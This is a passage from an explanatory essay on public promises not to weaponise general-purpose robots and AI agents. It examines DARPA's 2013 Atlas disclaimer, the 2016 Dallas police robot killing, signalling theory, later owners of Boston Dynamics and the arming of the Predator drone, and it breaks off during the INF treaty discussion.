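# Promises not to arm general-purpose robots and AI agents: the 2013 Atlas statement and the pledges that followed

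## What a no-weapons promise covers and who can make it

A no-weapons promise is a public commitment to keep a technology from becoming a weapon. Robot makers, drone makers and AI companies have all made such promises since the early 2010s. The US military's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), made an early one in its 2013 statement about the Atlas robot. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War.

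Some of these undertakings are disclaimers of weapons use and not, strictly, promises. In a disclaimer, the speaker states that it does not intend a technology as a weapon, but takes on no duty. A pledge is a promise about the speaker's own future conduct. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other robot makers made one in 2022 when they signed an open letter against weaponising their products, as the law firm Mintz recounts in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

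No-weapons promises mostly concern dual-use technology, which suits both civilian and military purposes without much change. A missile maker could not plausibly make such a promise, and a dishwasher maker would not need to. A general-purpose robot is dual-use almost by definition, since its maker sells it for many tasks and it can carry tools or loads that the maker did not choose. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools or controlling machines. It is dual-use for much the same reason, since its developer cannot list the tasks in advance.

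Any such machine has a funder that pays for the technology, a developer that builds it, and a user that operates it. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles. Each can make promises only about its own conduct. A funder's no-weapons promise does not bind the company it pays, let alone whoever owns the machine ten years later. To bind them, the funder has to get them to promise too, for instance by making that a condition of its funding.

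### Dallas, July 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on officers policing a protest in Dallas, Texas, and killed five. James (2016), in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing from the US Congress's research service, describes what followed. Officers cornered Johnson in a building and exchanged fire with him for hours, while a negotiator failed to talk him into surrendering. The police chief, David Brown, told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without exposing more officers. The team gave its bomb-disposal robot a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, drove the robot to a wall next to Johnson, and set off the charge, killing him. According to press reports at the time, no American police force had killed a suspect with a robot before.

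The machine was an Andros Mark V-A1 from Remotec, a subsidiary of the defence company Northrop Grumman. An operator steers it remotely using a camera, and its arm can lift between 60 and 145 pounds, depending on how far it extends. James notes that police ordinarily use such robots to inspect crime scenes, help in hostage negotiations and defuse bombs, though some police had already sent them in with tear gas or smoke grenades.

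The Dallas police used the robot without redesigning it. Brown told CNN that his officers "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes", as quoted in MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public-records requests, obtained the department's training material for the robot, seven slides from April 2003 that don't mention using it against a person. CBS News' *New Details On Robot That Killed Ambush Suspect* (2016) put the robot's price at about $150,000 and reported that the blast damaged its arm but left it working.

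Dallas had bought the robot for bomb disposal, and the feature listed in Northrop Grumman's catalogue was the ability to deliver an explosive device, as Lester (2018) wrote in *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon*. CBS News took the catalogue to mean that the company had designed the vehicle to kill if need be, which doesn't fit well with the rest of the evidence. However, the arm that places a charge beside a suspicious package can also be used to kill a person.

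It is also unclear who supplied the Dallas police with the robot. Remotec began in 1980 as a consultancy on remote handling for the nuclear industry and came to sell hazardous-duty robots to the military, first responders and police, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Remotec robot used to help kill Dallas shooting suspect* (2016). MuckRock says the robot arrived in May 2016 through the Pentagon's "1033" programme, which passes military equipment on to police, but the police told CBS News that they had used it since 2008. These may be two different robots, or one of the accounts may be wrong. James cites a count of 479 bomb-disposal robots that the Pentagon gave to police between 2006 and 2014.

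In Dallas, police turned a machine that nobody had built as a weapon into one in under half an hour, with no funder or developer supervising them. That matters for judging promises whether or not the police acted rightly. Many people think they did, and Brown said he would do it again. More than a year later, a grand jury declined to charge the officers, as CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported.

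### Four acts a speaker can rule out

If Remotec had made a no-weapons promise before 2016, whether the killing broke it would depend on which act Remotec had ruled out. This example is artificial, since Remotec's parent company makes arms.

It might have said that it did not design weapons. That statement would have been true on the morning of 7 July and still true the next day, because design is the developer's work and the officers did none.

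If the manufacturer of the robot used in Dallas had promised not to arm its machines, it would still have kept that promise, because the police supplied the explosive. A promise not to arm robots covers a case like Dallas only if the user makes it or the developer requires it as a condition of sale.

Remotec would have lost a large group of customers if it had promised not to sell to armed forces. If the Dallas robot did come through the Pentagon, the promise would also have kept that robot from reaching the police there, but it would not have stopped them from buying one directly from Remotec.

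A promise that rules out military use by anyone extends to users the speaker will never meet, but it does not cover city police, who could use a robot to kill a man in Dallas without anyone breaking the promise. It would also forbid an army to send an unarmed robot to fetch water. These four acts overlap, and they do not form a neat order from narrow to broad. A speaker can honestly give up one while leaving the others open, but a listener who hears only "no weapons" will probably assume that the speaker has given up all four.

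The verb "weaponise" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies between texts and is clear only from the exact wording. It can mean bolting a gun to a robot, or it can cover using a robot or an AI model to select or attack targets, even if the machine carries no gun.

### From press statement to statute

The form of a promise matters as well as its content. The table orders the forms from easiest to hardest to abandon.

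| Form | Whose conduct it governs | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Nobody's; it reports an intention | Embarrassment |
| Pledge | The speaker's own | Lost trust among customers, staff and fellow signers |
| Sales terms | Every buyer's | The seller withdraws service, or sues |
| Negotiated contract | Both parties', on the points they bargained over | Damages, or the end of the deal |
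| Statute | Everyone's, apart from those whom lawmakers exempt | Fines, prison, civil suits |

A statement or pledge is about the conduct of whoever makes it, while sales terms restrict a developer's customers, usually through a usage policy, the written rules on what they may do with a product or model. A company can therefore hold its buyers to a rule that it has never accepted for itself, and some companies accept a rule that they don't impose on their buyers.

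The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robotic device with a weapon mounted on it, punishable by up to five years in state prison for a first offence. People harmed by a violation could sue. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, but would have to file a public record of each use. These exceptions don't include killing a suspect, so on a plain reading the Dallas operation would have been illegal under the act.

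Yet the bill exempts the Pentagon, the National Guard and defence companies working within their Pentagon contracts. The strongest form of promise in the table would therefore not restrict military uses that a press statement might rule out. The bill is also not law, according to the latest record. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1, Mintz notes, and the last step listed in LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) is its referral to a Senate committee on 21 May 2026. A comparable bill came closer to becoming law in California, where both chambers of the legislature approved it unanimously in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too restrictive of police.

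### Cheap talk and costly signals

A press statement is easy to issue, whatever the speaker privately intends. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the standard assumption that the listener cannot verify the message and the speaker can lie without direct penalty.

Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed sender who messages a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender in equilibrium (where neither gains by changing strategy alone) divides the range of possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. A funder whose interest in weapons might lie anywhere from nil to intense would, at best, reveal that it was "low" or "high". The closer the two parties' preferences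 are, the more informative the messages. According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but the talk is equivalent to babbling if their interests are directly opposed.

A peaceful funder and a funder interested in weapons both want a robotics laboratory to accept their money, so both have reason to give it the same reassurance.

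Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how little the sentence is then worth. A listener begins with even odds on whether a funder is peaceful or interested in weapons. Suppose that a peaceful funder would disclaim weapons 95% of the time and an interested one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a funder who issues the disclaimer is peaceful is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

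The disclaimer has moved the listener from 50% to about 54% confident that the funder is peaceful. Silence would have been much stronger evidence, because only 5% of peaceful funders stay silent, compared with 20% of interested ones. A listener who noticed the missing disclaimer should drop from 50% to 20%. But any competent press office will include the disclaimer.

Suppose instead that the promise has a real downside, such as a penalty clause. Fewer funders of either kind will make it, perhaps 60% of the peaceful ones and 15% of the interested ones. A listener who hears it can now be 80% confident that the funder is peaceful. That confidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is four here and was barely above one for the free disclaimer. Such a promise is a costly signal, a statement or act that someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by making or abandoning.

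*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can try to make other states believe them. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment that a domestic audience will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the absence of bluffing is a puzzle, because the reasoning behind it does not apply in every real case. In a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both kinds of signal changed assessments of a leader's resolve. Resolve here means willingness to stand firm in a dispute, and a promise to hold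 back from something profitable may work differently.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the idea to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. It added two categories to Fearon's two: instalment costs, which a sender incurs over time (such as continuing verification of AI systems), and reducible costs, which a sender incurs up front but can offset by later conduct (such as investment in more interpretable models). CSET counts public policy statements as tying hands. That seems generous unless some audience would notice a breach and care enough to act on it. CSET also warns that companies may weigh such costs differently from governments.

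A promise can also fail even if it was sincere and required a real sacrifice when made. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and describes two difficulties that also apply fairly well to robots. One is a power shift, in which the gains from breaking a promise outgrow the penalty. For example, bad publicity may deter a company from arming a robot that can barely cross a room, but may not be enough once the robot would be useful in combat. The other is a type shift, in which the people who made the promise leave or change their minds.

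Policy on armed robots can change quickly. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots with explosives in extreme situations, as Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*. The police chief called it "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). A week later, after protests, the same board voted unanimously to ban the practice, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). This change was towards restraint, but another vote could reverse it.

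The strongest remedy Patell and Guest propose is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible for the promiser. Such a guarantee is hard to give for a general-purpose robot. To rule out what happened in Dallas, for example, Remotec would have had to build its robot without an arm.

Most promises about robots and AI agents come nowhere near that standard, and how much weight one deserves depends on the answers to five questions:

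1. Who spoke: the funder, the developer or the user?
2. What act did the speaker rule out, in the exact words?
3. Who else could use the technology, including police forces and second-hand owners?
4. Who could check? Verification means that someone other than the promiser has a way to find out whether the promiser is keeping its word.
5. What would breaking the promise cost, and would that cost still deter the speaker once a weapon had become worth having?

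## DARPA's 2013 statement about the Atlas robot

It is hard to say even who made the promise about Atlas. DARPA unveiled Atlas, a humanoid robot it had paid the robotics company Boston Dynamics to build, on 11 July 2013 in Waltham, Massachusetts. John Markoff wrote in The New York Times' *Modest Debut of Atlas May Foreshadow Age of ‘Robo Sapiens’* (2013) that the agency had stressed it was "not interested in designing either offensive or defensive weapons systems", and that officials wanted to build robots that could help the military provide assistance in disasters.

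Markoff paraphrased the disclaimer and attributed it only to "the agency". The only DARPA official he named was Gill Pratt, who spoke before the unveiling and managed the competition for which the agency had ordered Atlas. Pratt may well have been the source, but Markoff did not say so. A day later the newspaper corrected the spelling of Pratt's first name and the name of the agency, but did not change the disclaimer.

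In their own texts about the robot, DARPA and the Pentagon wrote only about disaster relief. DARPA's press release, *DARPA's ATLAS Robot Unveiled* (2013), covered the machine's specifications and the contest ahead. *DARPA-Funded Robot Designed for Disaster Relief Tasks* (Pellerin, 2013), from the Pentagon's news service, described a robot meant to help people deal with future disasters. Neither text mentions weapons. DARPA's programme page, *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology*, doesn't mention them either, and neither do the pages from DARPA's contest website that the Pentagon later released under freedom-of-information law. That release leaves out the site's list of frequently asked questions, which would have been a natural place for a disclaimer. The sentence that people repeat is a journalist's summary, though an official version may exist.

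Pratt made similar statements under his own name. In October 2012 he told reporters that the programme was not intended to develop robot soldiers, according to The New York Times' *In Contest for Rescue Robots, DARPA Offers $2 Million Prize* (2012). He said DARPA was aiming at "a different technical problem right now", which did not rule out developing them later. He went further in December 2013, writing in *Robot to the rescue*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the competition "will not develop lethal or fully autonomous systems" (Pratt, 2013). In the same sentence he conceded that some of its technology might eventually be used in such systems.

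That essay is the closest thing to a signed version of the disclaimer. It is also stronger in one respect, because "will not develop" is a pledge about conduct, while "not interested" describes only a state of mind. The pledge covers a single programme, but Pratt ran that programme and was in a position to keep his word.

### From "designing" to "using"

A later paraphrase that circulates online misattributes DARPA's statement to the whole Department of Defense. It also changes the content, to a denial that the department had any interest in using Atlas for offensive or defensive warfare.

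Markoff attributed the statement to DARPA, which funds research but does not command troops or decide what the Army buys. DARPA could therefore have no interest in armed humanoids while another part of the Defense Department ordered some. A statement from the department itself would have covered every American soldier who might one day operate Atlas.

Even as a statement by DARPA, the sentence makes sense only if it refers to the Atlas programme, because the agency was interested in designing weapons. *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge* (Thielman, 2015) mentions that it had developed a self-steering bullet called Exacto. When DARPA officials showed Atlas to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel in April 2014, they told reporters that it was a humanitarian machine and not a warrior. On the same visit, Hagel received an update on a new long-range anti-ship missile, according to AFP's *Pentagon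 scientists show off life-size Atlas robot* (2014).

The closest anyone came to a disclaimer for the whole Defense Department was in Defense One's August interview with Pratt, *Here’s What The Military’s Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015). The interviewer said Pratt had emphasised that neither he nor the department was trying to build armed ground robots "through this competition", and Pratt did not dispute this. The phrase "through this competition" again limits the claim to one programme.

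The change of verb matters at least as much, because soldiers could fit a rifle to a finished Atlas even if DARPA never designed a weapon. A promise about use would have ruled out arming the robot. The paraphrase also replaces "weapons systems" with "warfare", which includes much unarmed work, such as carrying supplies to a front line.

The table sets both wordings against some imaginary events.

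| Imaginary event | DARPA is not interested in designing weapons | The department is not interested in using Atlas for warfare |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA designs an armed Atlas but nobody deploys it | Contradicts it | Consistent, strictly read |
| The Army fits a gun to a finished Atlas and sends it into combat | Consistent | Contradicts it |
| The Army has an unarmed Atlas carry ammunition in a war | Consistent | Probably contradicts it |
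| City police use an Atlas to deliver a bomb | Consistent | Consistent |

Markoff reported only a disclaimer that a research agency did not want to design weapons. Someone who knows only the paraphrase will instead think that the Pentagon gave up using a robot on the battlefield.

### The contest behind the robot

DARPA ordered Atlas for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition prompted by the Fukushima nuclear accident. On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, workers entered the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand. They had to turn back when they reached their radiation limits, and the hydrogen built up and exploded in three buildings.

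American companies sent robots with DARPA's help. Pratt recounts that these were the PackBot, the TALON and the T-Hawk, all developed for tactical reconnaissance. Plant staff needed weeks of training to operate them, and by then the robots could do little except survey the damage and take radiation readings. So the programme behind the disclaimer began with an attempt to use military robots for civilian work, the opposite of the shift from civilian to military use that no-weapons promises are meant to prevent.

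DARPA wanted robots that could move through places built for people, handle ordinary tools, and take orders from someone with no training in robotics. In the simplest terms, the agency wanted to send a machine to turn the valve. It launched the contest in October 2012 and ran it in three stages. In June 2013, 26 teams from eight countries steered a simulated Atlas through three tasks on a computer. That December, 16 teams brought real robots to a speedway in Florida for eight tasks:

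- driving a utility vehicle and getting out of it
- walking over rough ground
- clearing debris from a doorway
- opening doors
- climbing a ladder
- cutting through a wall
- closing valves
- connecting a fire hose

At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, 23 teams had an hour to complete a similar course. Team KAIST of South Korea won the $2 million prize with its own robot, finishing in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. A Florida research institute came second, in about 50 minutes, with an Atlas it had programmed. DARPA spent around $95 million on the events, according to Defense One's *Will DARPA's Disaster Robots Ever Go to War?* (2015).

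The agency deliberately gave the operators a bad radio link. At the finals, teams received updates from their robots only every 30 seconds while the machines were indoors. Operators could not steer each limb, so they gave commands such as "open the door", which the robot had to carry out by itself. Pratt called this supervised autonomy and distinguished it from the autonomy of a machine that chooses its own goals.

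Atlas stood six feet two inches tall, weighed 330 pounds and had 28 hydraulic joints. A tether linked it to a power supply and to the computer its operator used to give it commands, according to DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts*. Boston Dynamics had derived it from PETMAN, an earlier humanoid it built for the US military to test chemical-protection suits on a moving body. A promise of no military use would have ruled out PETMAN, but a promise not to design weapons would have allowed it because it was never a weapon.

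Seven teams from the simulated round received an Atlas: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Hong Kong University, the Florida institute, the robotics companies TRACLabs and TORC, and Lockheed Martin, the world's largest defence contractor. Markoff's article lists six teams and leaves out Lockheed Martin, so his readers saw the disclaimer without learning that one of the robots was going to an arms maker. This was probably a mix-up, as two of the teams he named were building their own robots. Lockheed's Atlas, which the company called Leo, scored two points out of eight in the finals.

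Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI, 2013) valued the Atlas it received at $2 million. In *VRC Rules*, the rulebook for the simulated round, DARPA told entrants that it would decide later what would happen to the robots after the programme ended. DARPA thus kept control over who would have the robots next, and the rulebook set no limits on its choice.

DARPA had no control over the simulator it had paid for. Brian Gerkey ran the Open Source Robotics Foundation, the non-profit that built the software. The day before the unveiling, *DARPA Competitors Develop Robots for Disaster Response* (Pellerin, 2013) quoted him as telling reporters that "anyone in the world can do anything they want with this software".

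### What Pratt said about military use

At the same briefing, Pratt said that DARPA was "focused on the defense mission" and that the main reason for the contest was the security of citizens in disasters. He never claimed that the programme was civilian, and he saw no conflict between the two aims because disaster relief is one of the Pentagon's official missions. *DARPA Robotics Challenge From Trials to Finals* (Pratt, 2014), the slides for a talk he gave to a defence-industry audience, lists it as one of ten.

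Near the end of that talk he listed robotics skills the Defense Department still needed to develop, including working in "unstructured, austere environments", coping with intermittent communications and carrying out missions on which lives depend. The contest tested several of these skills, which are useful in a wrecked power station and would also be useful in a city where an enemy was jamming the radio.

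By the time of the finals, reporters were constantly asking him about weapons, and he answered openly. He told The Washington Post that "we cannot control what it is going to be used for", in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *Pentagon sees value in robot warriors*. He said society would have to decide how the technology was used, but that not developing it would leave people without help in disasters. Officials acknowledged in the same article that the robots' successors could one day serve as soldiers.

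A month later Thielman asked how DARPA had chosen which branch of science to advance. Pratt replied that better robots help everywhere, since the same technology does dull, dirty and dangerous work. For defence, he singled out logistics. He said that supporting one American soldier overseas cost between $750,000 and $1 million a year, largely because it is hard to deliver supplies safely in a dangerous area. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with the battlefield", although most people would say that a robot carrying supplies to soldiers in a war zone is taking part in a war.

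His position on armed robots was mixed. He told Defense One that humans would be better than machines at deciding whether to fire for years to come, at least where there was time to decide. He also thought it was the wrong time to ban autonomous weapons. Some armed autonomous systems already existed, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and he was sure there would be more. He was sincere about the disaster-relief programme he ran but had no general objection to robotic weapons, and the 2013 disclaimer was not a sign of one.

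### Three new owners and an electric robot

Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, five months after Atlas was unveiled and about a week before the Florida trials. Google executives said the company would honour existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself, according to a New York Times report quoted by eWeek. Those contracts included a $10.8 million agreement to supply Atlas robots for the DARPA contest, as ITPro's *Google acquires veteran robotics firm Boston Dynamics* noted.

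Google's statement was another disclaimer, since a company that "does not plan" to do something can change its plans. It was also later exaggerated. In June 2015 Thielman told Pratt that Google had said it was no longer selling to the Defense Department at all, and that some people in the armed forces resented this because so much public money had gone into Boston Dynamics. Pratt said DARPA didn't mind at all. He said civilian companies would drive down the cost and the military could later buy specialised versions, as it had with aircraft and mobile phones. A robot like Atlas could then return to military use without DARPA designing anything.

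Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2017 to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, took control in 2021. Atlas became much more capable over these years but remained a research machine. Boston Dynamics showed a lighter, untethered version in 2016, a backflip in 2017, and two robots completing a parkour course in 2021. In April 2024 the company retired the hydraulic robot and, the next day, announced an all-electric one with the same name.

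The electric Atlas is a product for factories. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics told investors in May 2026 that it planned to make 30,000 humanoids by 2028, with 25,000 of them going to the group's own car plants. Its reported output that May was four robots a month. The company says an Atlas can lift 110 pounds, which is well within the range of the arm on the bomb-disposal robot that police used in Dallas.

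### Why nobody seems to have armed it

There appear to be no public reports of anyone mounting a weapon on an Atlas, or of a military unit using one on operations. Armed forces don't publicise every trial, so this is weaker evidence than a documented refusal would be. Even if nobody has done either, there are better explanations than the 2013 statement, which could be the reason only if somebody wanted an armed Atlas and held back because of what DARPA had said.

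For the first few years, the robot wasn't good enough. At the unveiling, Pratt compared it to a one-year-old child, who can barely walk and often falls down. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) pointed out that the tasks at the finals would have taken a person less than ten minutes, while the robots had an hour. Many were still likely to fail. "Without the person, these machines could hardly do anything at all," Pratt told him. At the time of the finals, Defense One reported that robots like Atlas could be more than a decade away from action and were a poor fit for the hills of Afghanistan.

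Atlas was also noisy and very expensive. The bomb-disposal robot in Dallas cost less than a tenth of WPI's figure for an Atlas and could already deliver a bomb. An army that wanted an armed ground robot in 2015 had no reason to start with Atlas. Its limited ability is a weaker explanation for the period after 2017, when it could jump and run outdoors, although a robot that can do a backflip in a video may still be useless in combat.

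By then, however, the company's owner decided who its customers would be. From December 2013 the owner was Google, and any restraint it showed was its own policy. The case of Schaft, a Tokyo company that Google had also bought, shows how hard it is to tell whether such decisions reflect principle or business plans. Schaft won the Florida trials by a wide margin, then gave up DARPA's funding and later left the contest altogether. DARPA announced that Schaft wanted to concentrate on its first commercial product. Many roboticists suspected that Google did not want to work with the Pentagon, and Google declined to comment, according to the Daily Herald. Both reasons could be true, and neither is related to DARPA's lack of interest in weapons.

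The commercial market gave Boston Dynamics' owners their own reason not to arm its robots. CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* reported that people who followed Google in 2014 believed it wanted robots for factories and homes and might have little interest in supplying the military. Hyundai's motive is clearer, because it expects to use five out of every six of its humanoids in its own plants and does not need an army as a customer. Boston Dynamics has since adopted rules against arming its robots, which are a more direct reason for restraint than anything DARPA said.

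These explanations overlap, because Google and Hyundai wanted the company for the civilian buyers they expected, and civilian buyers became realistic only as the robot improved. It is hard to say how much each explanation contributed. But given all of them, we would expect an unarmed Atlas even if no one at DARPA had mentioned weapons in July 2013, so the fact that Atlas stayed unarmed is almost no evidence of the statement's effect.

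Better evidence might be a memo in which an officer asked for an armed Atlas and DARPA refused, citing its public position, or a clause in the Boston Dynamics contract that forbade weapons. No evidence of this kind seems to have become public.

The statement was also unlikely to have a lasting effect. DARPA never planned to continue the challenge after the 2015 finals. Pratt left that August, and he told Thielman that the agency's programme managers stay only two to five years. Patell and Guest call this difficulty a type shift, and at DARPA it happens predictably. The disclaimer also did not determine what the rest of the department would want from humanoids. In October 2026 the Army was exploring military uses for them through a competition (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*).

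### What the statement did achieve

None of this makes the statement dishonest, and it holds up well as a description of the programme's purpose. DARPA scored robots on tasks involving valves, doors, ladders and hoses, and nothing in the contest rewarded finding or hitting a target. DARPA opened the trials to the public, and families brought their children. From 2012 to 2015, Pratt described the aim in much the same way to newspapers, readers of a journal on nuclear dangers and a room of defence contractors.

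Critics thought the stated aim was irrelevant. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, went to the Florida trials to warn people. Payne's *Should a robot decide when to kill?* quotes him as saying that DARPA was "trying to put a face on it" when its real interest was in sending robots into urban combat in place of soldiers. Peter Singer, who wrote a book on military robots, criticised the researchers. WVTF's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame* (2014) reports that he reminded them that the D in DARPA stands for defence, and said that "too often scientists try and kid themselves" about having nothing to do with war.

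Gubrud claimed to know DARPA's motives, and the public evidence doesn't show that combat was the hidden purpose. Singer's point is harder to answer. A funder can sincerely want a rescue robot and also be glad of what its parent department learns along the way, as Pratt himself more or less said.

The statement may also have helped DARPA recruit teams. On a slide headed "Why a Disaster Response Challenge?", Pratt noted that everyone understands and appreciates disaster relief, and that the theme "enables participation" by the best performers from anywhere in the world. Eleven of the 23 teams in the finals came from outside the United States: Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Hong Kong. Some Americans had reservations about military work too. Alexander Leonessa, an engineer at Virginia Tech, which had entered the contest, told Defense One that he wasn't interested in developing robots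 for military purposes.

The disclaimer's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that drew teams in. The disaster theme would have appealed to civilian laboratories even if nobody had mentioned weapons, and so would the money. DARPA gave each of the seven teams building their own robots about $1.8 million for the first phase alone. If the disclaimer did bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away, they came to work on technology that DARPA expected to have military uses. Whether recruiting them counts in the statement's favour depends on whether they knew about that expectation.

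In his 2013 essay, Pratt wrote that DARPA had worked hard to describe the technology's dual-use nature honestly, particularly to teams that were sensitive about taking defence money. This is his own account, in an article whose research DARPA funded, and it would be good to have the teams' version. Still, the admission of dual use deserves more weight than the disclaimer, which was easy to make, because telling a wary laboratory that its work might end up in lethal systems could only make recruitment harder.

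## What the Pentagon did with other robots, from Predator to humanoid soldiers

Pratt was guessing when he conceded that technology from a rescue contest might end up in weapons. The Pentagon's record with other machines gives some idea of how well a robot's first purpose predicts its later ones. The Predator drone began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft, and the TALON robot began in bomb disposal. The Phantom humanoid differs because its maker has wanted to arm it more or less from the start.

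Nobody seems to have promised to keep Predator or TALON unarmed before the Pentagon armed them. Their histories can still show how much a robot's original purpose constrains the Pentagon once its officers want to use the robot for something else.

### How Predator got its missiles

In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the military nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb guns shelling Sarajevo. That July John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, started a programme for a drone that could watch an area for at least 24 hours while carrying 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) includes his memo. General Atomics, a Californian company, first flew the resulting aircraft in July 1994, and American crews then used it over Bosnia for its live video.

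The Pentagon resisted arming Predator for some years. In 1996 the House of Representatives put $10 million into a defence bill to test guided weapons on Predator or one of two other drones, which the sponsor, Curt Weldon, called "the next logical step". The Defense Department opposed the idea and congressional negotiators dropped it, according to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011). Congress had also given the Navy-run office in charge of drones authority over "nonlethal" ones only, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. On paper that was a firmer restriction than DARPA's 2013 disclaimer, but it applied to the office, not the aircraft, and the Air Force took full control of Predator in 1998.

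Thomas Cassidy, president of the company that made Predator, recalled that he and others there had imagined arming it from the earliest days. The wings already had hardpoints, strengthened places that could each carry up to 100 pounds.

During the war in Kosovo in 1999, NATO kept most of its pilots above 15,000 feet, out of reach of Serb missiles. Predator could fly below the clouds and find a tank, but the jet pilots could not see its video. Controllers in Italy had to describe the terrain by radio and hope that the pilots found the same tank. In April the Air Force gave Big Safari, its office for rapid modifications, three weeks to fit Predator with a laser for marking targets. On 2 June a Predator crew marked a building where a Serb military vehicle was hiding, and a jet bombed it. Predator carried no weapon, but some definitions of "weaponise" would already cover its part in the attack.

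Serbia agreed to peace terms the next day. Air Combat Command, which managed Predator, then removed the lasers because they weren't an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested them during the war, was furious when he found out. By then he headed Air Combat Command, and he ordered a change of direction.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2000 | Jumper announces that he will arm Predator |
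| 21 June 2000 | He chooses the Hellfire missile |
| 17 October to 22 December 2000 | Work stops over a treaty question |
| 23 January 2001 | Engineers fire a Hellfire from a Predator on the ground |
| 16 February 2001 | First launch in flight, without a live warhead |
| 7 October 2001 | First strike in combat |

The Hellfire was an Army helicopter missile that weighed about 100 pounds, and the Army already had more than 11,000. Engineers estimated that they could fit it to Predator for $485,000, though nobody knew whether the launch would knock the fragile aircraft out of the sky. Jumper gave them $3 million. The first launch in flight came nine and a half months after his announcement, and the first strike came 17 months after it. That strike, on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men whom the Americans took for bodyguards of the Taliban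 leader.

The project to arm the Predator was already under way when the hunt for Osama bin Laden made it more urgent. In September 2000 unarmed Predators twice filmed a man whom analysts believed to be bin Laden. The second time, no submarine was in position to fire a cruise missile at him. As in Kosovo, people could see a target on a screen but had no good way to hit it. If the Pentagon had turned its 1996 opposition into a promise, that promise would have become harder to keep at this point, because arming the drone was now much more valuable than when Weldon proposed it.

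### The treaty question

Big Safari had to stop work for 10 days in 2000 while it waited for congressional leaders to approve the project, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 caused a much longer delay. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between roughly 300 and 3,300 miles. It defined a ground-launched cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight and is "a weapon-delivery vehicle".

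In September 2000, the State Department's general counsel advised that an armed Predator would be a missile banned by the treaty. Predator was an unmanned, winged aircraft that took off from the ground, and its range fell within the range the treaty covered, as Lopez reported for Flight International when the tests stopped. With a Hellfire under each wing, it would also deliver weapons.

Until the Pentagon settled the matter, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft. So the engineers took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses, and ran wires from a launcher on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done everything they were allowed to do, then waited nine and a half weeks. Jumper, meanwhile, urged the Air Force's chief of staff not to allow the State Department's opinion "to stand or to ripen".

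The Pentagon cleared the project on 21 December. Its written reasons were still classified in 2014, but Whittle's later book, which the National Security Archive summarises, credits an argument from Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official. Clarke said that a cruise missile by definition had a warhead, whereas Predator was only a platform, with landing gear, and was meant to return. The distinction is sensible, but the treaty's definition mentions neither warheads nor landing gear, and the State Department's reading looks at least as natural.

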